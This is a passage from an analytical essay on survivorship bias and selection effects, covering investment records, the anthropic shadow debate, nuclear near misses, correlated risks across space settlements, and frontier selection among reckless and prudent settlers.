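Now suppose the observer arrives at the end and looks for an actor with fifty safe years. She wants to know how dangerous the technology is, and all 100 of its users faced the same risk. She would almost certainly find a survivor at either level of risk, so finding one leaves the odds about even. With only ten users, finding a survivor would raise the probability of the lower risk to 64 per cent, because at the higher risk there would be a fair chance of finding none. She would learn far more by counting the survivors among the 100, since about 78 should remain at the lower risk and about eight at the higher.

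Thomas makes the same point in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) with the example of a man who seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is little or no evidence for the diet, because he would probably have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had chosen ten people on the diet at random when they were young and all had reached 100, the diet would look very good.

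Looking only at survivors distorts the answer less when the question is which actors are safe. Suppose half of the 100 actors use a design with a 0.5 per cent yearly risk and half use one with a 5 per cent risk. About 39 of the first group and four of the second survive, so a survivor picked at random has a 91 per cent chance of using the safer design. The chance would be the same if the observer had picked an actor at the start and watched it survive. *Inference About Survivors* (2011) draws this distinction for investments. The more of an investor's uncertainty is common to all the assets, the more she should adjust for the fact that the asset she is assessing survived.

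### Investment records

Survivors' records overstate how well a risky strategy works. If reckless actors grow 2 per cent a year faster than prudent ones but have a 5 per cent chance of total ruin each year, every survivor will show a 2-point advantage. The reckless group as a whole, however, will lose about 3 per cent a year relative to the prudent, and the difference between the two figures is the yearly chance of ruin.

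In *Survival*, Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) studied this problem in finance. They modelled a market as a random walk with an upward drift and a floor, as Goetzmann (2000) explains in *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*. A market that hits the floor closes and drops out of the data. The remaining markets show higher average returns than an investor could have expected in advance, and a higher floor widens the gap.

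Brown and colleagues also found that, among survivors, high risk appears to bring high returns even when it doesn't. Suppose low-risk funds each gain or lose 10 per cent in a year, with equal probability, while high-risk funds gain or lose 40 per cent. Both kinds earn nothing on average. If every fund that loses more than a quarter of its value closes, the low-risk funds all survive and still average zero, but the surviving high-risk funds show a gain of 40 per cent.

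The distortion is greatest early in a surviving market's history. In the model, the market's average return is higher near the beginning than near the end, because a market that starts close to the floor must rise soon to survive, and once it has risen it can survive a bad year. A young reckless actor that copies the early years of an old one is therefore copying the part of its record that depended most on luck.

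The size of survivorship bias depends on what happened to the missing cases. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart (1997) reviews estimates of 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points a year for American mutual funds. Most mutual funds hold many shares and do not borrow much, so one that closes has usually performed poorly without losing everything. A technology that destroys its users would produce a much larger bias.

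Whole stock markets sometimes disappear, for example after a revolution. Goetzmann and Philippe Jorion collected returns for 39 countries and found that American share prices rose by 4.3 per cent a year after inflation between 1921 and 1996, compared with a median of 0.8 per cent for the other countries. They also found 11 "emerging" markets with records from before international investors took an interest in them. These markets returned 1.3 per cent a year in the earlier period and 23.7 per cent afterwards. Some of these economies may have improved, but investors also tend to notice a market when it is doing well.

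Brown and colleagues suggested that survival might explain why American shares have returned so much more than safe investments, but the evidence has not supported this. When Goetzmann and Jorion weighted other countries by the size of their economies, the American lead over them shrank to less than one percentage point a year, too little to explain the gap between American shares and safe investments. Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, add that a large bias requires an unrealistically high chance of market failure. If failed markets lose everything, about nine in ten would have to fail over 75 years to make the survivors' returns 3 percentage points a year too high. Survivorship bias is therefore a strong explanation for a good record only where ruin is common.

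### Why the best records can mislead

Copying only the most successful survivors can make an observer more likely to imitate lucky ones, even when the aim is to avoid them. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, modelled players whose early results affect their later chances, more strongly in some cases than in others. According to *A normative theory of luck*, exceptional success tends to occur where this effect is strong, and early luck can outweigh merit in those cases.

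In a simplified version, half the players are skilled and have a 90 per cent chance of winning a round, while the rest have a 50 per cent chance. Nine players in ten play 50 independent rounds. For the tenth, the result of the first round repeats in all the others. A player with 45 wins is almost certainly skilled, because an unskilled one would hardly ever win so often in independent rounds. But a player who wins all 50 has only about a 65 per cent chance of being skilled, because most perfect records come from players whose first win was repeated.

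*A normative theory of luck* also describes a 1991 model in which competition is so intense that winning takes excessive risk. The winners are more likely to be those who gambled than those with the best strategy. In a race for a dangerous technology, the leader's success may likewise reflect how much risk it took.

Repeated selection does not always solve the problem. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated 50 firms, each with either high skill, which added one point to its performance, or low skill, which added nothing. Each firm also drew an amount of luck when it entered the market and kept it for life. In every period the worst-performing tenth closed, and new firms with a 50 per cent chance of high skill replaced them.

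When luck followed a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When extreme luck was more common, the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50 per cent, because firms eventually needed an enormous score to survive and one point of skill hardly helped them reach it. With extreme luck more common, a firm that scores above 2 has a 63 per cent chance of being skilled, compared with 53 per cent for a firm that scores above 10.

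When firms drew new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms rose steadily under both distributions, because each period was a separate test. A long record is therefore good evidence of caution only if the actor's luck could have changed. An actor that happened to build a reactor on a site that never floods will avoid flood damage every year without having been careful.

### When prudence gets the credit

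The same error can make caution look more protective than it is. Suppose 100 prudent and 100 reckless actors all face a 5 per cent yearly risk of ruin from a cause neither group can influence, such as a plague. After fifty years, about eight of each remain. A historian who studies only the prudent survivors may conclude that caution saved them, even though about as many reckless actors survived.

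Sweden and Switzerland considered building nuclear weapons during the Cold War and decided against it, while Britain and France built them. None of the four has suffered a nuclear attack. Measuring the effect of restraint would require a difference in the rate of disaster between the two groups, so these records don't show that restraint protected Sweden and Switzerland.

Records also leave out actors whose restraint helped to destroy them. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had a long-standing law against killing. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived from the mainland with guns, and killed or enslaved them. Hunter-gatherers who refused to farm and lost their land are missing from history for a similar reason. If prudent actors tend to lose to aggressive neighbours and reckless ones tend to ruin themselves, each strategy will look safer than it was when judged by its survivors.

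Survivors may also have become careful only after a close call. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. Precautions they took after the crisis can't explain how they got through it.

### The anthropic shadow

People who study their own civilization's past will always find that it survived, because nobody would be left to study it if it had destroyed itself. They also have no histories of other civilizations for comparison, only what they can infer from the lack of detected signals from space. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have prevented their existence. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that nobody could have survived to observe.

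In their simplest model, P is the chance that a catastrophe occurs in some period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. For people who exist afterwards, the chance that a catastrophe lies in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If half of 1,000 Earth-like planets suffered a huge volcanic eruption that only one in ten survived, 550 planets would still have inhabitants: 500 that had no eruption and 50 that survived one. Only one in 11 of these inhabited planets would have an eruption in its past, so their inhabitants might put the risk at 9 per cent when it was really 50 per cent, or 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record deserves no confidence as a guide to events that would certainly have wiped out humanity.

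### Thomas's reply

Thomas accepts the calculation but denies that the planet's inhabitants should multiply their estimate by 5.5. They know how many eruptions there were and also that none was fatal. Long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and he thinks Ćirković and colleagues overlook this evidence.

Suppose life on a planet has lasted 11 periods, including one eruption that it had a one in ten chance of surviving. The inhabitants are trying to decide whether the risk of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in 11.

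| Evidence | Its chance if the risk is 1/2 | Its chance if the risk is 1/11 | Which risk it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life has survived 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row contains the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Survivors tend to have seen few eruptions, so a single eruption suggests a higher risk than it seems to. But the first row favours the lower risk much more strongly. Counting one eruption in 11 periods and ignoring survival gives the same combined odds of 72 to 1, because the one in ten chance of surviving an eruption is the same under both hypotheses and cancels out.

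Thomas argues that the inhabitants' survival is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, even though they could not have observed anything else. An observer watching from Mars would live to see the Earth destroyed, so she could plainly treat its survival as evidence that such eruptions are rare. People on Earth know the same facts about its history, so Thomas thinks they should draw the same conclusion.

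Toby Crisford's earlier *Against Anthropic Shadow* similarly concludes that the straightforward estimate is probably acceptable. The disagreement depends partly on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers still dispute. Someone who assumes that there are very many inhabited planets, and thinks of herself as a random pick from those that have lasted this long, is like the man who went looking for centenarians. Her planet's survival then proves much less. Thomas's Martian example suggests that this reasoning is wrong, since we can ask about the Earth in particular.

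The two approaches can give similar estimates in practice. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to put an upper limit on the rate of cosmic disasters that would destroy the Earth and everything near it, using the date of the Earth's formation as evidence rather than our survival. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the disasters happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas calculates that counting our survival as ordinary evidence raises this figure to 4.5 billion years.

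These long records concern natural disasters. Even if Thomas is right, 200,000 years of human survival are no evidence about the danger of weapons invented in the last century.

### The decades without nuclear war

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, so the world has gone 77 years with nuclear-armed rivals and no nuclear war between them. Taken at face value, this is good evidence against a very high risk. If the risk were 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been about 2 per cent. But at 1 per cent a year it would have been 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent a year 93 per cent, so the record favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only two to one. Over a century, a risk of 1 per cent a year implies a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war, while 0.1 per cent a year implies a 10 per cent chance.

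The anthropic shadow would change little here, even if Ćirković and colleagues were right about it. They concentrate on natural hazards and mention nuclear war only in a list of threats to humanity's existence. Most nuclear wars would probably leave people alive to record them. If there was a 50 per cent chance of war over the whole period and a 90 per cent chance that humanity would have survived it, their formula raises the estimated risk by only 6 per cent of its value.

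Near misses supply further evidence, and survival filters them less, because people live to report them. Four are especially well known:

- In October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, dissuaded him.
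- In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked their radars and satellites and found nothing.
- In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.
- In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile, and aides brought President Yeltsin the case used to authorize a nuclear launch.

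Four such events in 77 years is about one every 19 years. The yearly risk of war from this source is that rate multiplied by the chance that a near miss leads to war. Nobody knows that chance, so the table shows what different values would imply.

| Chance that a near miss leads to war | Chance of getting through all four | Yearly risk of war | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 0.05% | 5% |
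| 10% | 66% | 0.5% | 41% |
| 30% | 24% | 1.6% | 79% |
| 50% | 6% | 2.6% | 93% |

Surviving four near misses is evidence against the last row but barely helps distinguish between the first two. To narrow the range, historians have to examine what would have happened if Petrov had believed the warning on his screen. His superiors might have doubted a report of only five missiles, and some analysts think the 1995 incident never came close to causing a war.

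The count is also incomplete. The public did not learn of the submarine's nuclear torpedo until decades later, and governments may still be concealing more recent incidents. But some of the early dangers led to better procedures, so the average since 1949 may be too high for today.

CodeSOTA's *Anthropic Shadow*, an unsigned online explainer, lists three of these four episodes as moments when history could have ended. It raises its estimate of extinction risk because observers exist only in the histories where humanity survived. Thomas's argument implies that this correction is a mistake. The near misses are a reason for concern because they happened, and an observer on Mars would find them just as worrying.

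### What a narrow escape reveals about the world

In *Which World Gets Saved*, Philip Trammell considers what else people would learn from preventing a catastrophe. He asks whether humans might eventually become entirely peaceful or always be prone to outbreaks of violence. An asteroid is equally likely to strike either kind of world, but a world war is more likely in the violent one, so people who work to prevent nuclear war are disproportionately saving violent worlds.

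For example, suppose the two kinds of world are equally likely, and that without such efforts a nuclear war would destroy 10 per cent of peaceful worlds and 50 per cent of violent ones. If the efforts prevent a war, the chance that the world is violent rises to 83 per cent. If the world avoids war without their help, the chance that it is peaceful rises to 64 per cent. Survival without a rescue is therefore mild evidence that a world is peaceful, while a narrow escape is stronger evidence that it is violent.

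Trammell is interested in how good the future would be. In the extreme case where a violent civilization's future would be worse than none, he compares the risk of world war to a fuse that puts out the lights before the house burns down. Such a war would also kill every peaceful person in that civilization. But Trammell allows that the future might be good in both violent and peaceful worlds, in which case the argument only affects which dangers deserve the most effort.

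Readers of the essay pointed out that a nuclear war could begin by accident, which would not show that people are violent. Trammell agreed that this weakens his example, since much of the work against nuclear war reduces accidents too. Another reader objected that one leader's decision to start a war would be poor evidence about humanity, because people differ and respond to their circumstances. The same caution applies to Arkhipov and Petrov, because even if their judgement prevented a war, other officers could have been on duty and might have acted differently.

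## Space settlement and selection among separate worlds

Settling other worlds might protect human populations from one another's disasters, as separation protects Sagan's civilizations. Some catastrophes that now threaten everyone would then be local, lowering q, the fraction of catastrophes that are shared.

### Independent and common risks

Suppose humanity lives on ten worlds, each with a 10 per cent chance of ruin every century. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If there is also a 1 per cent chance each century of a disaster that destroys every world at once, the total risk rises to about 1 per cent, almost all of it from that disaster.

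The table gives the chance of losing every world within a century. In the last column, each world has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that destroys them all.

| Worlds | Independent risks only | With a 1% common risk | With a 0.1% risk to all from each world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% | 1.0% |
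| 100 | almost none | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Most of the benefit comes from the second world. If the common risk is fixed, adding worlds after the third makes almost no difference. If every world can endanger all the others, three is the safest number, and with a little over a hundred worlds humanity is in as much danger as it was on one.

Risks can also be partly linked. If two worlds each had a 10 per cent chance of ruin, and the ruin of one raised the other's chance to 30 per cent, the chance of losing both would be 3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the risks were independent.

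Over longer periods, survival depends on whether survivors resettle the worlds that fail. If they never do, the last of ten worlds with independent risks fails after about 2,800 years on average. If they restore all ten at the start of every century, the average is about a trillion years. A 1 per cent risk each century of a catastrophe that destroys all ten at once would cut that to about 10,000 years.

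### Dangers that cross space

How much protection distance gives depends on what would have to travel.

| Danger | What would carry it | Protection from distance |
|---|---|---|
| Climate damage, asteroid impact | Nothing | Good, even on Mars |
| Pandemic | Infected travellers | Good if the voyage is long or the settlement can refuse ships |
| War | Missiles, ships, saboteurs | Weak within the solar system, better between stars |
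| Self-replicating machines | The machines themselves | Weak if they can build spacecraft |
| Hostile AI | Radio signals or spacecraft | Weak if the settlement runs software from elsewhere |
| Dangerous ideas | Radio signals | Weak wherever people stay in contact |

*Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks that disease, war, tyranny and bad values are all somewhat more likely to strike one planet if they have struck another. He considers a few risks almost completely correlated across planets, including hostile AI and vacuum collapse, a speculative event in which space itself would change state and destroy everything in its path. He concludes that settlement alone cannot make humanity safe.

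*Space settlement and the time of perils* questions whether hostile AI belongs in that group, because a transmission needs a receiver. A settlement could refuse to run programs from a world in trouble. But a settlement in daily contact with Earth would probably run Earth's software all the time, so it would have to take precautions before it knew of any danger.

Disease is easier to stop. With present rockets, a trip to Mars takes six months or more, long enough for most infections to cause symptoms on the way. A germ designed to stay hidden for years might still get through.

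Two worlds can also fail for the same reason without anything dangerous passing between them, for example if both rely on the same mistaken theory.

### How separate a settlement has to be

A settlement that needs medicine or spare parts from Earth will fail soon after Earth does, so it cannot protect humanity from extinction until it can survive alone. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* considers a self-sustaining Martian settlement of a million people and cites an estimate that building one that could feed itself would take at least a century. Growing food would not be enough, since the settlers would also have to make their own air, drugs and electronics. Unless a much smaller settlement could survive alone, a settlement begun today would not help prevent human extinction this century.

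How far away a settlement must be to protect humanity depends on the danger. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014), a self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars would protect humanity from climate change, an asteroid impact or a war confined to Earth. Humanity would need a colony at another star to survive a war between planets or a disaster involving the Sun. Only a species spread over much of the galaxy would be safe from exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts.

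Colonies at other stars are a distant prospect, since today's fastest probes would need on the order of 100,000 years to travel as far as the nearest stars.

### The dispute over safety

The philosopher Ian Stoner argues that a Mars colony would protect people only from natural disasters specific to Earth, because settlers would bring war and environmental destruction with them. Gottlieb, in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, replies that a nuclear war could happen on Mars, but a war on Earth need not break out there too. Even if both worlds face the same dangers, humanity is much safer on two worlds than on one, as long as the disasters don't coincide.

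Stoner would rather spend money on asteroid detection, seed banks and better ways to preserve knowledge. Gottlieb answers that asteroid detection helps only against asteroids, that researchers have questioned how well refuges on Earth would work, and that Mars could be a step towards safer places. But he does not show that Mars is the better investment in the near term, when a refuge on Earth might already be working and a Mars colony would still depend on Earth.

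Others think settlement would make humanity less safe. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expansion into space has already increased the danger of nuclear war and would create further dangers. The rocket that launched the first satellite was a Soviet missile designed to carry nuclear warheads. People who can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Deudney expects independent settlements to be hard to govern and prone to war, and he advises against founding them for the foreseeable future.

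The philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would evolve into many species, each with its own culture, politics and religion. These species would live in permanent fear of one another and often fight. Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a common ruler would live this way, and the distances between stars would make a common ruler impossible.

*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, objects that these problems belong to a distant future of galactic settlement and have little bearing on Mars. It also ridicules Torres's suggestion that someone might build weapons able to destroy a galaxy. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns into energy would release.

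But a settler's enemy only has to destroy one world. A 1,000-tonne ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would hit a planet with the energy of about 100,000 megatons of TNT, many times the yield of all today's nuclear weapons combined. Any civilization that can send such ships to settle other stars can also use them to attack.

The reply's main argument is that aggression is a product of natural selection, which our distant descendants will have left behind. But it also argues that a species devoted to making spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips and fill the universe with its own values, which is natural selection too. If settlers copy themselves, differ from one another and compete for worlds, they are still subject to natural selection.

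Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, note that interstellar war may be too difficult to coordinate, because sending a message across 50 light years and receiving a reply takes a century. They add that peaceful cooperation would face the same difficulty. Distant settlements could therefore hardly negotiate or enforce an agreement to restrain dangerous technology.

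The dispute depends largely on how much of the present danger is confined to Earth. Suppose Earth has a 10 per cent risk of ruin per century and a second world would face a separate risk of the same size. Founding the second world then makes humanity safer unless it creates a new risk to both worlds of more than about 9 per cent. If nine tenths of Earth's risk comes from things that would destroy both worlds anyway, a new shared risk of about 1 per cent cancels the benefit.

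### What a frontier selects for

Even if humanity survives on many worlds, reckless settlers may come to hold more of them than prudent ones. For example, a reckless lineage might found a new world every 200 years from each one it holds, and its worlds might last 500 years on average before the settlers ruin them. A prudent lineage might found one every 500 years from each world it holds, and its worlds might last 10,000 years on average.

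While empty worlds are plentiful, each lineage grows at its founding rate minus its rate of ruin. This net rate is 0.3 per cent a year for the reckless and 0.19 per cent for the prudent. If both start with the same number of worlds, the reckless lineage holds about 245 times as many after 5,000 years, even though its worlds keep destroying themselves.

As with predators in separate patches, the result reverses once empty worlds run out and the only vacancies are ruined ones. If settlers cannot seize occupied worlds, and vacant ones go to each lineage in proportion to the ships it sends, the reckless gain ground only if

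(reckless ships ÷ prudent ships) > (reckless rate of ruin ÷ prudent rate of ruin),

where each quantity is an average per world. In this example, each reckless world sends 2.5 times as many ships as a prudent one but is 20 times as likely to fail in any year, so the prudent take over. They would lose this advantage if reckless settlers could capture their worlds, much as wide migration helped the faster-killing viruses in Kerr's experiment.

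Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models the moving edge of settlement, where empty worlds never run out. In the model, ships land at "oases" such as stars, build up resources and launch more ships. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. Hanson concludes that the settlers at the edge will eventually be those who advance at the highest average speed they can sustain.

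That speed is the distance between one oasis and the next divided by the time from landing at the first to settling the second. Suppose oases are 10 light years apart and ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so each trip takes 100 years. Settlers who spend 50 years at each stop reach a star 1,000 light years away after 15,000 years. Settlers who spend 200 years making each world safe and stable take 30,000 years, and by then the faster settlers have taken the good places.

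At the edge of settlement, an average of only one ship from each oasis founds a new colony. If a colony can launch a thousand ships, selection therefore also favours flying them faster even if 999 are lost. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson similarly expects competition to produce ever faster and riskier voyages.

Selection at the frontier still favors some kinds of care. In Hanson's model, a million ships that can penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones, so settlers invest heavily in sturdiness. He also finds that settlers who want their descendants to keep up should not leave the solar system until economic growth there has slowed. But selection at the frontier doesn't favor care for a world after its main fleet has left, and Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy fuel and moves on.

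This outcome requires settlers with different values, colonies that make their own decisions, and enough time for selection. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that whether rapacious settlers prevail depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. *Space races* points out that his earlier model assumes short journeys and therefore many generations. If ships cross very long distances in one flight, there are few generations in which selection can change the settlers.

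More patient settlers might also follow in a second wave. If it moved at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would have reached about half the first wave's volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance. Hanson acknowledges that he did not examine such waves closely. Prudent settlers could come to hold the interior while reckless ones still led at the edge.

### Fast and slow civilizations

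If settlement spreads so easily, the galaxy should be full of settlers by now, unless nobody else exists or something stops them. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, propose that exponentially growing civilizations exhaust their resources and collapse, perhaps even after filling the galaxy. Slow-growing ones can last, but they have not reached us yet.

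Exponential growth has a physical limit. If a civilization's use of resources grows by 1 per cent a year and it gathers them from a sphere of space, the sphere's radius must grow by a third of a per cent a year. Beyond a radius of 300 light years, the edge would have to move faster than light. Growth must then slow, but it does not follow that the civilization will collapse.

As evidence of collapse in human history, Haqq-Misra and Baum cite Easter Island, where many writers have blamed a population crash on the islanders' use of their resources. In 2024, however, J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues studied ancient DNA and found no sign of a crash before Europeans arrived. Haqq-Misra and Baum's example of slow growth is the !Kung San of the Kalahari, who show that intelligent people need not expand exponentially.

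Wright and colleagues reject the proposal because one exception would be enough to fill the galaxy. They build on a 1975 argument by Michael Hart and use the term "monocultural fallacy" for applying an explanation that might suit one culture to every culture of every species throughout history. Suppose each civilization independently has a 99 per cent chance of burning out or staying at home. The chance of no exception is then about 90 per cent among ten civilizations, but only about 0.004 per cent among a thousand.

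The exception need not grow quickly either. Wright and colleagues imagine colonies that each launch one ship every 10,000 years, at about the speed of today's probes and without ever improving their technology. Stars drift past one another, which keeps bringing new ones within reach and spreads the settlers through the galaxy. They fill it in at most a billion years, about a tenth of its age. A civilization with a stable population could do this, since it might launch ships out of curiosity or because of a political quarrel.

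One colony's collapse would not bring down the rest, either. Wright and colleagues compare settlers to the early humans who left Africa. Bands could ruin their surroundings and die out while the population as a whole kept spreading.

Their calculation still requires colonies to have some prudence. Colonies that launch a successful ship only once in 10,000 years must last longer than that on average, or they will disappear faster than they spread. The reckless lineage in the earlier example, whose worlds last 500 years, would die out at that launch rate. An exception therefore has to either last a long time or launch ships quickly. If the same cause prevented both everywhere, the civilizations would not be independent, and even a thousand of them might produce no exception. Haqq-Misra and Baum do not identify such a cause.

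They claim only that our failure to observe other civilizations makes it somewhat more likely that humanity must grow sustainably to avoid collapse. They allow that the limits to growth might lie beyond a single planet, and that unbroken exponential growth might be possible even if no civilization has achieved it. In *The Grass of the Universe*, Likavčan (2024) uses their proposal to think about how people can live viably on Earth. What we know about Earth supports the case for living that way much better than guesses about other civilizations do.

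### Survivors that hide

In *Too Damned Quiet?*, an essay written in 2005, the physicist Adrian Kent (2011) suggests that selection among worlds might remove the conspicuous ones. He supposes that life is fairly common and that some species attack others for their planets. Inhabited planets are far apart and hard to find, so the easiest targets are those that reveal themselves. Over time, most of the species left would be inconspicuous.

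Some might hide deliberately. Others might survive because they lacked the curiosity to send signals or explore, or because their habitat looked worthless.

Kent sees a difficulty in his proposal, which is that an attacker may give itself away, because anyone watching will notice when a noisy planet suddenly goes quiet. Fear of being seen might therefore deter attackers and leave noisy species safe. But even a species that prefers to hide might destroy a noisy neighbour before that neighbour draws predators to the area. Kent expects a mixture of strategies and claims only that selection may have made conspicuous species much rarer.

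The survivors of this process need not be peaceful or careful with technology. A species that runs reckless experiments would escape attack if it sent no signals, while a prudent species might be attacked because it broadcast greetings. Kent also doubts that advanced species would have no interest in a planet like ours, since a few individuals with borrowed equipment might be able to conquer it for amusement. He admits he cannot show that hiding is the most likely outcome, and no observation yet supports it.

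### How little the silence can decide

Intelligent life may be rare, or civilizations may destroy themselves, grow slowly or hide. All these explanations predict the silence we observe, so the silence gives almost no reason to prefer one to another. It is evidence against the idea that the galaxy contains many old civilizations that expand and make themselves obvious, but only limited evidence, because searches for radio signals have covered only a tiny part of the possibilities.

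Hanson's model makes the silence even harder to interpret. He predicts that a wave of fast settlers would leave behind large quiet regions with unused resources and the occasional untouched system like ours. If we see no neighbours, it could therefore mean that reckless settlers died out or that they passed by long ago.

In *Fermi and Lotka*, Peacock (2018) thinks we can explain the silence from other civilizations without relying on any single danger, because a species has to survive many dangers in succession before others could detect it. He proposes that the number of survivors falls as an inverse power of the number of dangers, a pattern he borrows from statistics on scientific publications and other fields. It is a guess that this pattern applies to civilizations.

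If every species has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each danger, about one in a thousand survives ten, and the survivors are no safer than the rest. If instead each species has its own chance, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, one in 11 survives ten dangers, and survivors have, on average, a 92 per cent chance of surviving the next. Elimination has then left safer species, though they may owe their safety to a quiet star or a sturdy planet instead of prudence. We know of only one survivor, and we would have to compare many to find out which explanation is right.

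Physical remains would be more informative than silence. Wright and colleagues propose looking for the waste heat of civilizations that use much of a galaxy's starlight, and Haqq-Misra and Baum recommend searching the solar system for alien probes. A probe could come from a slow civilization that still exists or from an empire that collapsed. Even if we found its makers' planet in ruins, we would have to work out whether they had destroyed themselves or a neighbour had destroyed them.
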